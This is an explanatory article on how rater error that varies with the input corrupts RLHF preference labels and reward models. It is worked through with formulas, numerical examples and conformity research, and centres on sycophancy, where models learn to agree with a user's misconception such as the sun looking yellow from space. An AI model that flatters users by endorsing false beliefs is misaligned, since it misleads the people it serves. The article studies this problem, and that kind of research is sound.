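# Input-dependent rater error in human and AI preference feedback

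## How preference labels train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots, on judgments of which of two answers is better. The rater who makes these judgments can be a person or another AI model. Raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. For example, someone who reliably picks the clearer of two recipes may do no better than chance when comparing two proofs in number theory. Input-dependent rater error is error whose frequency or direction varies with the question and the answers being compared. A model trained on these judgments can learn the raters' mistakes along with what they get right.

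Suppose a user writes that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and asks for a comment. One answer agrees and adds a fluent paragraph about the temperature of the sun's surface. The other corrects the user, explaining that the sun looks white from above the atmosphere and yellow from the ground because air scatters some of its blue light. The belief comes from a list of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compiled in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to study sycophancy, which is agreement with a user who needs correcting. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty and placed this one in the hardest.

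The preference pair consists of the prompt x, the two answers y and y′, and a label showing which answer the rater preferred. The prompt's stance is the user's belief. This is a mixed pair because one answer endorses the stance and the other corrects it.

### From the label to the trained model

The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of language models then used the same method with written answers instead of clips. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

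A preference label carries very little information. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces on which raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. Developers then reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training, so a hesitant choice and an emphatic one produce the same label. The label also doesn't show whether the chosen answer is true. If both answers are false, a rater who picks the less false one has done the job properly.

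A reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, with a small extra layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how raters choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

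Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

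Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss to minimise is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Suppose the rater picks the agreeing answer about the sun. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69, and the next training step raises the agreeing answer's score and lowers the correction's. If the correction scores 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05 and the push on both scores is nearly twice as strong. The formula has no term for rater error, so a mistaken label has the most effect where the reward model ranked the answers correctly by the widest margin. Over many labels, the changes cancel out when the gap in score equals the log-odds of the raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose the correction, a sufficiently flexible reward model ends up scoring it higher by log(0.6/0.4),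 or about 0.41.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher reward. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. This penalty, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the new and old models assign to the same answers, and it grows as the new model shifts probability onto answers the old one would almost never have produced. The penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense.

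A setting, β, controls how much departure a given gain in reward can justify. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) divides the penalty by β, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure, whereas Lambert's textbook multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger value means less. If the reward model scores agreement above correction on the sun prompt, this optimisation step moves probability from the correcting answers to the agreeing ones.

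A developer can also use the reward model without training the language model any further. In best-of-N, the language model generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With N = 16, a batch of answers about the sun might contain eleven corrections and five agreements, and the user would receive a correction only if one of the eleven scored highest. N plays the role of β here, since a larger N tends to produce a higher top score.

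The rater can also be a language model, called an AI judge. In Constitutional AI, the method with which Anthropic introduced this idea on a large scale, a model reads the prompt, one or more written principles and two answers marked A and B, then chooses one of the answers. Low price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent. The judge's choices, including its mistakes, enter the loss in the same way as a person's.

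### One error rate for every question

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater comparing two answers of nearly equal quality will often pick the slightly worse one, but the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality widens. In practice, people sometimes press the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, reasoning that people have "a constant probability of making an error" however large the difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fits the constant to data instead, and notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they chose 10%.

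Half of all random responses match the intended option, so responding randomly 10% of the time is equivalent to reversing 5% of labels. The assumption can then be stated as one number, the flip probability ε, which is the chance that the recorded label is the reverse of the one the rater would have given without the error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, includes simulated raters whose choices are reversed with a fixed probability ε. The assumption still appears in current handbooks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a correction for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels, given one known ε, and the guide suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data.

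Under this assumption, the sun question, a pancake recipe and a proof are all equally likely to be mislabeled. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that most methods for handling noisy labels rely on such a uniform rate, but that raters in preference data disagree more on complex and ambiguous prompts.

One attraction of the assumption is that, if it holds, rater error does only mild damage. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the sun pair, and without error 600 would choose the correction and 400 the agreement, perhaps because the agreeing answer is better written. If each rater reverses their choice with probability 20%, on average 120 switch away from the correction and 80 switch to it, so the correction still wins, but by 560 to 440. In general, a flip probability ε multiplies the difference between the vote share and one half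 by 1 − 2ε, which stays positive as long as ε is below one half. The developer therefore needs more labels than without error, but can recover the right order with enough of them.

Suppose instead that the 20% error rate applies only to raters who would have chosen the correction, because something draws them towards agreement. As before, 120 of them switch to agreement, but nobody switches the other way, so the count is 480 for the correction and 520 for agreement. Fewer labels are wrong than before (120 against 200), yet agreement now has the majority. A reward model that fits these labels will score agreement higher. Collecting another million labels of the same kind will only make its estimate of this wrong preference more precise, because directional error doesn't average out as random error does.

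Whether rater error favours one answer and whether it depends on the input are separate questions. Raters can err more often on proofs than on recipes without favouring either answer. Such errors weaken the majority preference more on proofs, but they don't reverse it anywhere as long as the error rate stays below one half. Error that does favour one answer usually depends on the input, and a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) shows why. Each item has 20 numerical features, and its true reward is the sum of those features weighted by w*. The simulated annotator compares true rewards with zero-mean random noise added. The simulated AI teacher has no noise but uses the weights w* + μv, where v is a fixed direction and μ is the strength of the bias. For two items with features z and z′, the teacher's comparison is therefore off by μv·(z − z′), which is zero when the items are alike along v and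 grows as they differ. The simulation picks v at random, but suppose v represented agreement with the user. The teacher would then fairly compare two answers that both correct the user, but its comparison would be biased if one answer corrected the user and the other agreed. Because the teacher is consistent, repeating the same comparison would not reveal the bias.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. That comparison may be right, but human labels can still be biased. Lambert's textbook also lists sycophancy among the biases that enter preference data and traces it to the human labelers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise concludes from research on annotators that variation in labels is often structured rather than random. Casper and colleagues add that mistakes can be correlated across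 annotators, and they list common misconceptions as one cause of bad labels. Adding more raters who share a misconception does little to correct the errors it causes.

### What makes a label wrong

Calling a preference label wrong assumes that one of the answers really was better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes this assumption explicit in *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda. The page describes a problem it calls systematic human error. A model produces text, code or actions. Human raters, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, express preferences among these outputs, and developers use the preferences to align the model, which knows more about the task than the raters do. The outputs have a quality that someone could know in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time of rating, for instance because it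 may depend on their consequences. The raters have limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in their reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI treats getting good outputs despite these limitations as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing the rules of the rating process so that fallible raters still produce a sound result.

The supposition suits the colour of the sun. It suits a program, which either runs or fails. It does not suit everything that raters judge. Lambert sets two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish beside the question of who is president of the United States, and only the question about the president has a right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more everyday case of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Raters who part ways over such pairs have made no error, though the usual training treats them as if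 someone had: Casper and colleagues complain that current techniques model differences among evaluators as noise, so that the majority wins. (Some economists doubt that there is any stable preference to record.)

Choosing between two real responses often involves both taste and fact. A rater may like one response for its warmth in agreeing with the user and the other for its truth in correcting them. Sharma and colleagues gave their crowd-workers minimal instructions. The workers saw the prompt and the responses and had to say which was better, without looking anything up. Liking warmth is a matter of taste, but it becomes an error when it leads a rater to choose a false answer over a true one on a question where the user needed the truth. That judgment depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that reward models reflect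 human approval rather than human benefit.

### Two causes of directional error

Many things can bias raters in a predictable direction, including the length of an answer. Two of them most directly affect whether a model tells its users the truth.

A social-pressure error is a wrong judgment caused by the user's stance or the apparent opinion of others. A rater may know that the sun looks white from space and still choose the answer that agrees with a friendly user who says otherwise, because contradicting the user seems unkind. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour whatever feels supportive or face-saving, even when they do not share the user's belief.

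An expertise error occurs when a rater judges wrongly because they lack the knowledge to tell which answer is better. AISI gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading code whether it will run. Such a rater may guess, in which case the error on that pair is random. Or the rater may rely on visible features, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout, in which case the error systematically favors the faulty program whenever it is the more polished one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for fluent wrong answers as a common fault of preference data.

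Kindness and ignorance can produce the same label. If a user says that the sun is yellow in space, a rater who shares that belief will choose the answer that agrees, and so will a rater who knows better but wants to spare the user's feelings. If the user only asks what colour the sun is, without stating a belief, the kind rater has no reason to choose the false answer, but the misinformed rater will still choose it. A short lesson on the scattering of light should correct the misinformed rater's choices but not change the kind rater's.

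## Writing rater error as a function of the input

The kind rater and the misinformed rater give the same wrong label on the sun question, but they err on different prompts. To describe where each errs, we need a formula in which the error depends on the prompt and the two answers. Two such formulas are in use. One reverses a finished choice with some probability, while the other builds the error into the choice itself and better distinguishes pressure from ignorance.

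### Flipped labels

Let p be the probability that a rater would prefer y to y′ if nothing went wrong, and p̃ the probability that the recorded label favours y. The label can favour y in two ways: the rater prefers y and the label stands, or the rater prefers y′ and the label flips. With flip probability ε,

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

A constant ε gives the uniform error described above. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) keeps the formula but lets ε vary with the prompt and pair of answers, as ε(x, y, y′). It assumes that the rater first forms a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then something external corrupts it, such as a distraction or a person tampering with the data. This account fits a slip of attention better than ignorance, since a rater who is wrong about the sun's colour never formed a correct preference that could be corrupted. The formula still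 works for ignorance if p stands for the choice the rater would make with the missing knowledge.

Letting ε vary across prompts changes the outcome even when its average stays the same. Suppose that, without error, raters would choose the better answer 80% of the time on every prompt, so p = 0.8. With ε = 0.2 everywhere, p̃ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so most choices still favour the better answer. Now suppose ε is 0.05 on 80% of prompts and 0.8 on the other 20%, perhaps those in which the user states a misconception. The average is still 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2.

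| Prompts | Share of data | ε | p̃ | Reward gap that fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, uniform error | 100% | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| First group, varying error | 80% | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Second group, varying error | 20% | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.75 |

Without error, the fitted gap would be 1.39. When the error varies, the fitted gap for the first group is close to that, but on the second group the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. In both datasets, 68% of labels favour the better answer, because 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.68. A developer who checks a random sample of labels and looks only at the total would therefore find the two datasets equally good. To see the difference, the developer would have to split the sample by type of prompt, which requires some idea beforehand of where the errors lie.

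The order reverses when the error rate exceeds one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved this for classifiers trained on labels that flip at a different rate for each example. If the rate stays below one half everywhere, the best classifier for the corrupted labels is also the best for the clean ones, provided the classifier is flexible enough. The guarantee weakens as the highest rate ρ approaches one half, because a classifier's excess error on clean labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on corrupted ones. That factor is about 1.7 at ρ = 0.2 and 10 at ρ = 0.45.

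Although the order of the two answers stays the same, the reward gap shrinks. An ε of 0.4 reduces p = 0.8 to 0.56, and the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.24. Two pairs that differ equally in quality can therefore end up with very different gaps if their error rates differ. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to worry too much about this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They prove that optimising a language model against a reward model that ranks every answer correctly raises the language model's average true reward, whatever the size of the gaps.

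The halfway rule also assumes that both choices are equally likely to flip. Menon and colleagues give a more general formula with a separate flip rate for each true label. It covers the earlier case in which only raters who would have chosen the correction switched, and a 20% rate was enough to reverse the majority. Nishimori and colleagues show that unequal rates do no extra harm when they depend on the position of an answer. Suppose the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and labels flip only in the other 20%, half of the time. Shuffling the positions turns this into a uniform 10% error. But shuffling cannot help when the bias depends on content, since an answer that agrees with the user keeps its advantage in either position. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. If that annotator always picks GPT-4,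 every pair in which GPT-3 did better is mislabelled, so the flip rate for those pairs is well above the limit of one half that their proof requires.

Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's implicit rewards for the two answers. They designed these features to be the same whichever answer the label favours. The estimate can therefore reflect a higher error rate on long, convoluted pairs, but it doesn't directly use information about which answer sides with the user.

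### Reliability and bias

The flip model gives the frequency of error and leaves out its cause. A second model starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, which sets the log-odds of choosing y equal to the reward difference, and adds two terms:

log[P / (1 − P)] = κ(x)[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] + b(x, y, y′).

P is the probability that the rater chooses y, r is true quality, κ(x) is the rater's reliability on prompt x, and b is the bias term. When κ(x) = 1 and b = 0, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

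If a correct answer is 2 points better than its rival, a rater with κ = 1 and no bias chooses it 88% of the time. This rate falls to 62% with κ = 0.25 and to 50% with κ = 0. Lowering κ alone never takes the rate below 50%, but bias can. With κ = 1 and a bias of −3, the log-odds become 2 − 3 = −1, and the rater chooses the correct answer only 27% of the time.

The two terms also interact. A rater chooses the wrong answer more often than not when the bias in its favour exceeds κ times the gap in quality, so a small bias is enough to mislead a rater who knows too little to tell the answers apart. With a bias of −1, the rater with κ = 1 still chooses correctly 73% of the time, but the rater with κ = 0.25 does so only 38% of the time.

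Social pressure belongs in b, since it acts only on mixed pairs and its direction depends on the user's stance. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias they study as a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, rather than for one side of a debate. On the sun question, b would favour "yellow" when the user says yellow and "white" when the user says white. Lack of expertise lowers κ if the rater guesses. If the rater relies on length or a confident tone instead, lack of expertise also enters b, but this part of b does not change with the user's stance. Shapira and colleagues also consider raters who favour an answer because it matches their own belief. They expect this to matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since the user and the rater then share the same misconception.

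For any single pair, the flip model and the log-odds model can be made to agree. In the worked example, ε = 0.8 with p = 0.8 has the same effect as κ = 1 with b = −2.14. Their predictions diverge as the gap in quality grows. If the correct answer is better by 4 points, the rater chooses it only 21% of the time under the flip model with ε = 0.8, but 87% of the time under the log-odds model with b = −2.14. The log-odds model seems a more believable account of a kind rater, who may accept a pleasant falsehood about the sun but would probably object to a dangerous one about medicine. Slips such as pressing the wrong key fit the flip model better.

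Writing reliability as κ(x) assumes that it is the same for every pair of answers to a prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines what happens when raters attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. There may then be no set of scores that fits the log-odds, and the Bradley-Terry fit can even reverse the true ranking. Suppose a prompt has three answers, with A better than B and B better than C. A is a long proof that raters skim, so it beats B only 51% of the time and C only 55%. B and C are short, and B beats C 95% of the time. The better answer in each pair wins most of the time. But a reward model gives each answer one score, and when raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their total wins. Over 1,000 comparisons of each pair, A wins 1,060 times and B wins 1,440 times, so uneven attention gives B the higher score without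 any rater bias.

### Ancestors in medicine, testing and crowd labelling

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answers may be unknown. Their method alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating each observer's error rates from those answers. Each observer has a table with a rate for every combination of true and recorded answer, so the method can represent someone who misses a symptom more often than they record one that isn't there, but an observer's table is the same for every patient.

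In 2009, *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, added difficulty to a model of people who label images online. The model sets the log-odds of a correct label equal to the labeller's ability multiplied by the easiness of the image. This is close to κ times a gap in quality. As an image gets harder, the chance of a correct label moves towards 50%, and it falls below 50% only for a labeller with negative ability, who tends to be wrong on every image. In one simulation, good labellers got 95% of hard images right, poor ones got 54% right, and everybody got the easy ones right. The method inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. The method matched the reference answers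 from two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

A labeller who is competent in general but wrong about one kind of image does not fit this scheme. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) describes each labeller by how noisily they perceive an image, how they weigh its features, and where they set the threshold for answering yes. One person may distinguish ducks from geese but confuse ducks with grebes. A person whose threshold is off will consistently mislabel borderline images, so the threshold acts as a bias term. Whitehill and colleagues' method omits this term, and in Welinder and colleagues' simulations it did worse than a majority vote when labellers' thresholds differed widely. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, 2010) presents a method in which each annotator's expertise varies with the example.

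Menon and colleagues' theory of label noise belongs to a separate line of work on what a classifier can learn from noisy labels alone, often without knowing which rater gave each label. In one version, they assume that labels are most likely to be flipped where the true label is most uncertain, because people make more mistakes on hard examples.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, place a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale. Versions for human graders add each grader's severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied such a model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The ratings covered summaries of 639 news articles by 19 sources, most of them language models. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After adjustment for severity and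 for raters' habits in using the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The new ranking comes from the same ratings, so its accuracy depends on the assumptions about the raters. Severity matters less for preference pairs than for ratings, because a harsh rater who marks down both answers equally still prefers the same one. A bias towards agreement still affects the preference on a mixed pair, because it favours only one of the answers.

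Methods that estimate each rater's error require a record of who gave each label, which preference datasets do not always include. They also require raters to label some of the same items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item, with enough overlap to link all the raters. When no true answers are supplied, these methods infer them largely from agreement among raters. If most raters share a misconception, the few who know better will appear unreliable.

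### The rater's own state

The same person may judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add a variable s for the rater's state, which covers mood, attention and emotional strain during the work. Perceived quality becomes r(x, y | s). Since the dataset doesn't record s, the reward model learns from an average over the raters' states. In the log-odds model, a tired rater might have a lower κ, and a distressed one might have a different b.

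Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly interested in states that push many raters in the same direction. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give under strain, and δ(x) the resulting change in the probability of choosing y. The average probability then changes by fδ(x). With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split raters 50 to 50 splits them 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap shifts by about 0.12. Shared conditions also reduce how much information the labels provide. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in a group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation for preference raters.

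The hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any redirection. The evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. They offer five predictions and a plan for an audit. One prediction is that the preference for validating answers increases with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing content. Only companies with rater-level records can test this. The hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable over time once the analyst accounts for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. No one has yet shown that it explains the behaviour of any particular model, but it is a reason to record working conditions and timestamps along with labels.

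### What labels alone cannot separate

The log-odds model would be most useful if a developer could fit it to preference data and read off the bias. In an important case this is impossible. Suppose every answer carries a bonus a(x, y), for instance for agreeing with the user, and the bias in a comparison is the difference between the two bonuses: b(x, y, y′) = a(x, y) − a(x, y′). Substituting this into the model gives

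κ(x)[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] + a(x, y) − a(x, y′) = κ(x)[r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)],

where r*(x, y) = r(x, y) + a(x, y)/κ(x).

The right-hand side describes an unbiased rater whose idea of quality is r* instead of r. If κ(x) > 0, the two raters choose with identical probabilities on every pair, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

On the sun question, suppose the correction is better by 2 points, κ is 0.5, and the agreeing answer gets a bonus of 1.5. The log-odds of choosing the correction are 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, or a probability of 38%. If a second rater has the same reliability and no bias, but sincerely considers the agreeing answer better by 1 point, the log-odds are 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, again 38%. The first rater knows which answer is better but favors agreement, while the second has different standards or a mistaken belief, and even a million labels from each would not distinguish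 them. The labels don't determine reliability either, because doubling every reward and halving κ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary reward-model training sets κ to 1 and b to 0, so it learns the mixture κr + a.

Several recent papers reach versions of this limit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* concludes that comparison probabilities alone cannot separately identify reward, attention and a rater's default leanings. *BA-DPO* (2026) divides bias into a part that all annotators share and each annotator's deviation from it. A trained model can learn the shared bias as part of its reward, like any other feature of an answer, but it can't represent the deviations because it has no information about which annotator gave each label. Comparing annotators can therefore reveal how they differ, but not the bias they all share, which affects the reward most.

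Some errors can be detected from the labels. If raters favour whichever answer comes first, swapping the order reveals it. Uneven attention can produce inconsistent preferences among three answers. For any fixed set of scores, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but in the example with the skimmed proof they add up to about 2.8. The developer can conclude from this that a single set of scores doesn't describe the raters, but can't tell which answer is best. Neither test detects a constant bonus for agreement.

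Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, before preference labels were used for chatbots. They consider an observer who knows exactly how a person acts in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. They split the behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is free to vary. The same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do, a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite, or a person who wants nothing and acts by rote.

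Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation fails when many explanations fit the same behaviour. The three degenerate explanations are among the simplest, since each amounts to a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction. The sensible explanation, which attributes reasonable goals and recognisable human failings, is likely to be more complex. Reversing both its goals and its planner also gives another explanation of about equal complexity. The log-odds model is far more restrictive than this setting, because it allows a rater to depart from quality only through κ and b, but it still does not identify a. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what people value or how they err that observed behaviour cannot supply. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational,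 which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

For factual questions, the developer can obtain much of the missing information. The most direct source is pairs whose correct answer the developer already knows. If raters choose the false answer on these pairs, the developer can attribute the choice to error and estimate the size of that error. Whitehill and colleagues suggested holding the known answers fixed to improve the estimates for everything else. The developer still has to assume that a true answer deserves the higher reward, but this is easy to defend for a question like the colour of the sun.

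Another way is to change something that should affect the bias but not the quality. Suppose the rater above sees the sun question without the user's stated belief, and the bonus for agreement disappears. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer rise from −0.5 to 1 (a probability of 38% to 73%), and the difference of 1.5 is the bonus. This works only if removing the belief leaves quality and reliability unchanged, and the answers may need rewriting, since "you're right" makes little sense to a user who has claimed nothing. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes a similar case for users whose confirmation bias can't be detected passively, and adapts reward-tampering techniques to probe them. Lack of knowledge can be tested in the same way by supplying reference material, which should raise κ.

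Other kinds of measurement address only part of the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* suggests recording response times, which might help to distinguish a hasty choice from a close one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward with an average and a spread. Preferences alone cannot identify the two separately, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding judgments of whether a single answer meets each of two fixed standards makes it possible to identify both. But if the same biased raters make those judgments, the judgments will also include the bonus for agreement.

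### Whether there is a preference to err from

All of these formulas assume a stable r from which the rater departs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no stable r exists for many of the questions put to raters. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, an annotator scored a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

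Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that annotator's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Excluding the more inconsistent half of annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. That half also rated harm about 13 points lower out of 100, so their variation did not average out.

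These figures show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't establish that the filtered labels are better. Prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator whose ratings vary may be drawing real distinctions. The appendix also reports that 17 prompts changed their majority label when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some of these changes may come from halving the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

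Their argument applies less to questions of fact. How harmful a request is depends partly on values, and a rater may have no settled view for the label to record. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The colour of the sun, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's view, so r can refer to the truth of the answer rather than to the rater's attitude. The model already covers a rater who has no opinion and guesses (κ = 0) and one who is swayed by the wording (a bias term). Their evidence still suggests that either may be common in practice.

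In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold preferences they have just expressed, using a technique adapted from psychology in which the experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. The paper's other two experiments covered AI judges and reward models.

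The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were close to random. The swap came after the choice, when the participant could no longer see the two answers side by side, so it tests memory and willingness to object as much as preference. The written justifications also suggest that the choices weren't close to random. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the participant's reasons matched the answer they had really chosen, though the page showed the other one. In 21% the reasons matched the substituted answer, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. In the remaining 9%, participants reported the swap. Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, and Wu checked the results by hand.

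The experiment gives at most a hint about factual questions. One participant chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". This is only one case, and Wu does not compare factual pairs with matters of taste, but it suggests that a rater's written reasons are weak evidence that the rater checked the facts. A more direct test of stability, which Wu lists among the next steps, would give the same rater the same pair again later, without a swap, and count how often the choice changes. On pairs with a known answer, this test could also separate raters who guess, and so change their choices, from those who repeat the same mistake.

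## Human raters under pressure to agree

A rater who picks the answer that agrees with the user about the sun may know it is false and choose it because it supports the user. The rater may instead share the user's false belief, or may have seen that other raters chose that answer. All three causes produce the same label but have different remedies.

A rater who already held the user's false belief has made an expertise error. But if the rater had no opinion and believed the claim because the user stated it confidently, the user's stance caused the error.

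### Pleasing others and trusting others

Asch (1955) studied these motives in an experiment described in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. A student sat with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others had secret instructions to all give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students tested went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers on those 12 trials, although about a quarter of them never did.

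The students' error rate rose from 3.6% against one opponent to 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors to about a quarter of their usual rate. In interviews afterwards, some students said they had decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results.

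Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named these two motives. Normative influence leads people to do what others expect of them, as when a rater spares the user's feelings. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, as when an unsure rater takes the user's word for something.

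Deutsch and Gerard ran several versions of Asch's test on 101 students to separate normative pressure from the use of other people's judgments as information. Each student judged two series of lines, and three other people gave wrong answers on a total of 24 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others made 7.1 errors on average. In another version, students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. They still made 5.9 errors on average. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people also use the judgments of others as information. However, many students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so some normative pressure probably remained.

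In another version, the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the five most accurate of twenty groups. This shared reward for accuracy raised errors to 12.5, about half of the critical trials, and seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group.

Later experiments have reproduced Asch's result, often with lower rates of conformity. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33% on line judgments and a conformity rate of 38% on political statements. They also cite an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects to the usual account of Asch's experiment because about 68% of the answers on its critical trials were independent.

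Asch's figures probably overstate the pressure on someone comparing two chatbot answers. That rater usually works alone and sees one user's opinion, and a single opponent had very little effect in Asch's experiment. But Asch's lines were easy to judge. Deutsch and Gerard's students made somewhat more errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.6 per series, against 2.2 with the lines in view), and a rater may be much less sure about chemistry than those students were about lines. The log-odds model predicts this pattern because the same bias term b has more effect on a rater whose reliability κ is low.

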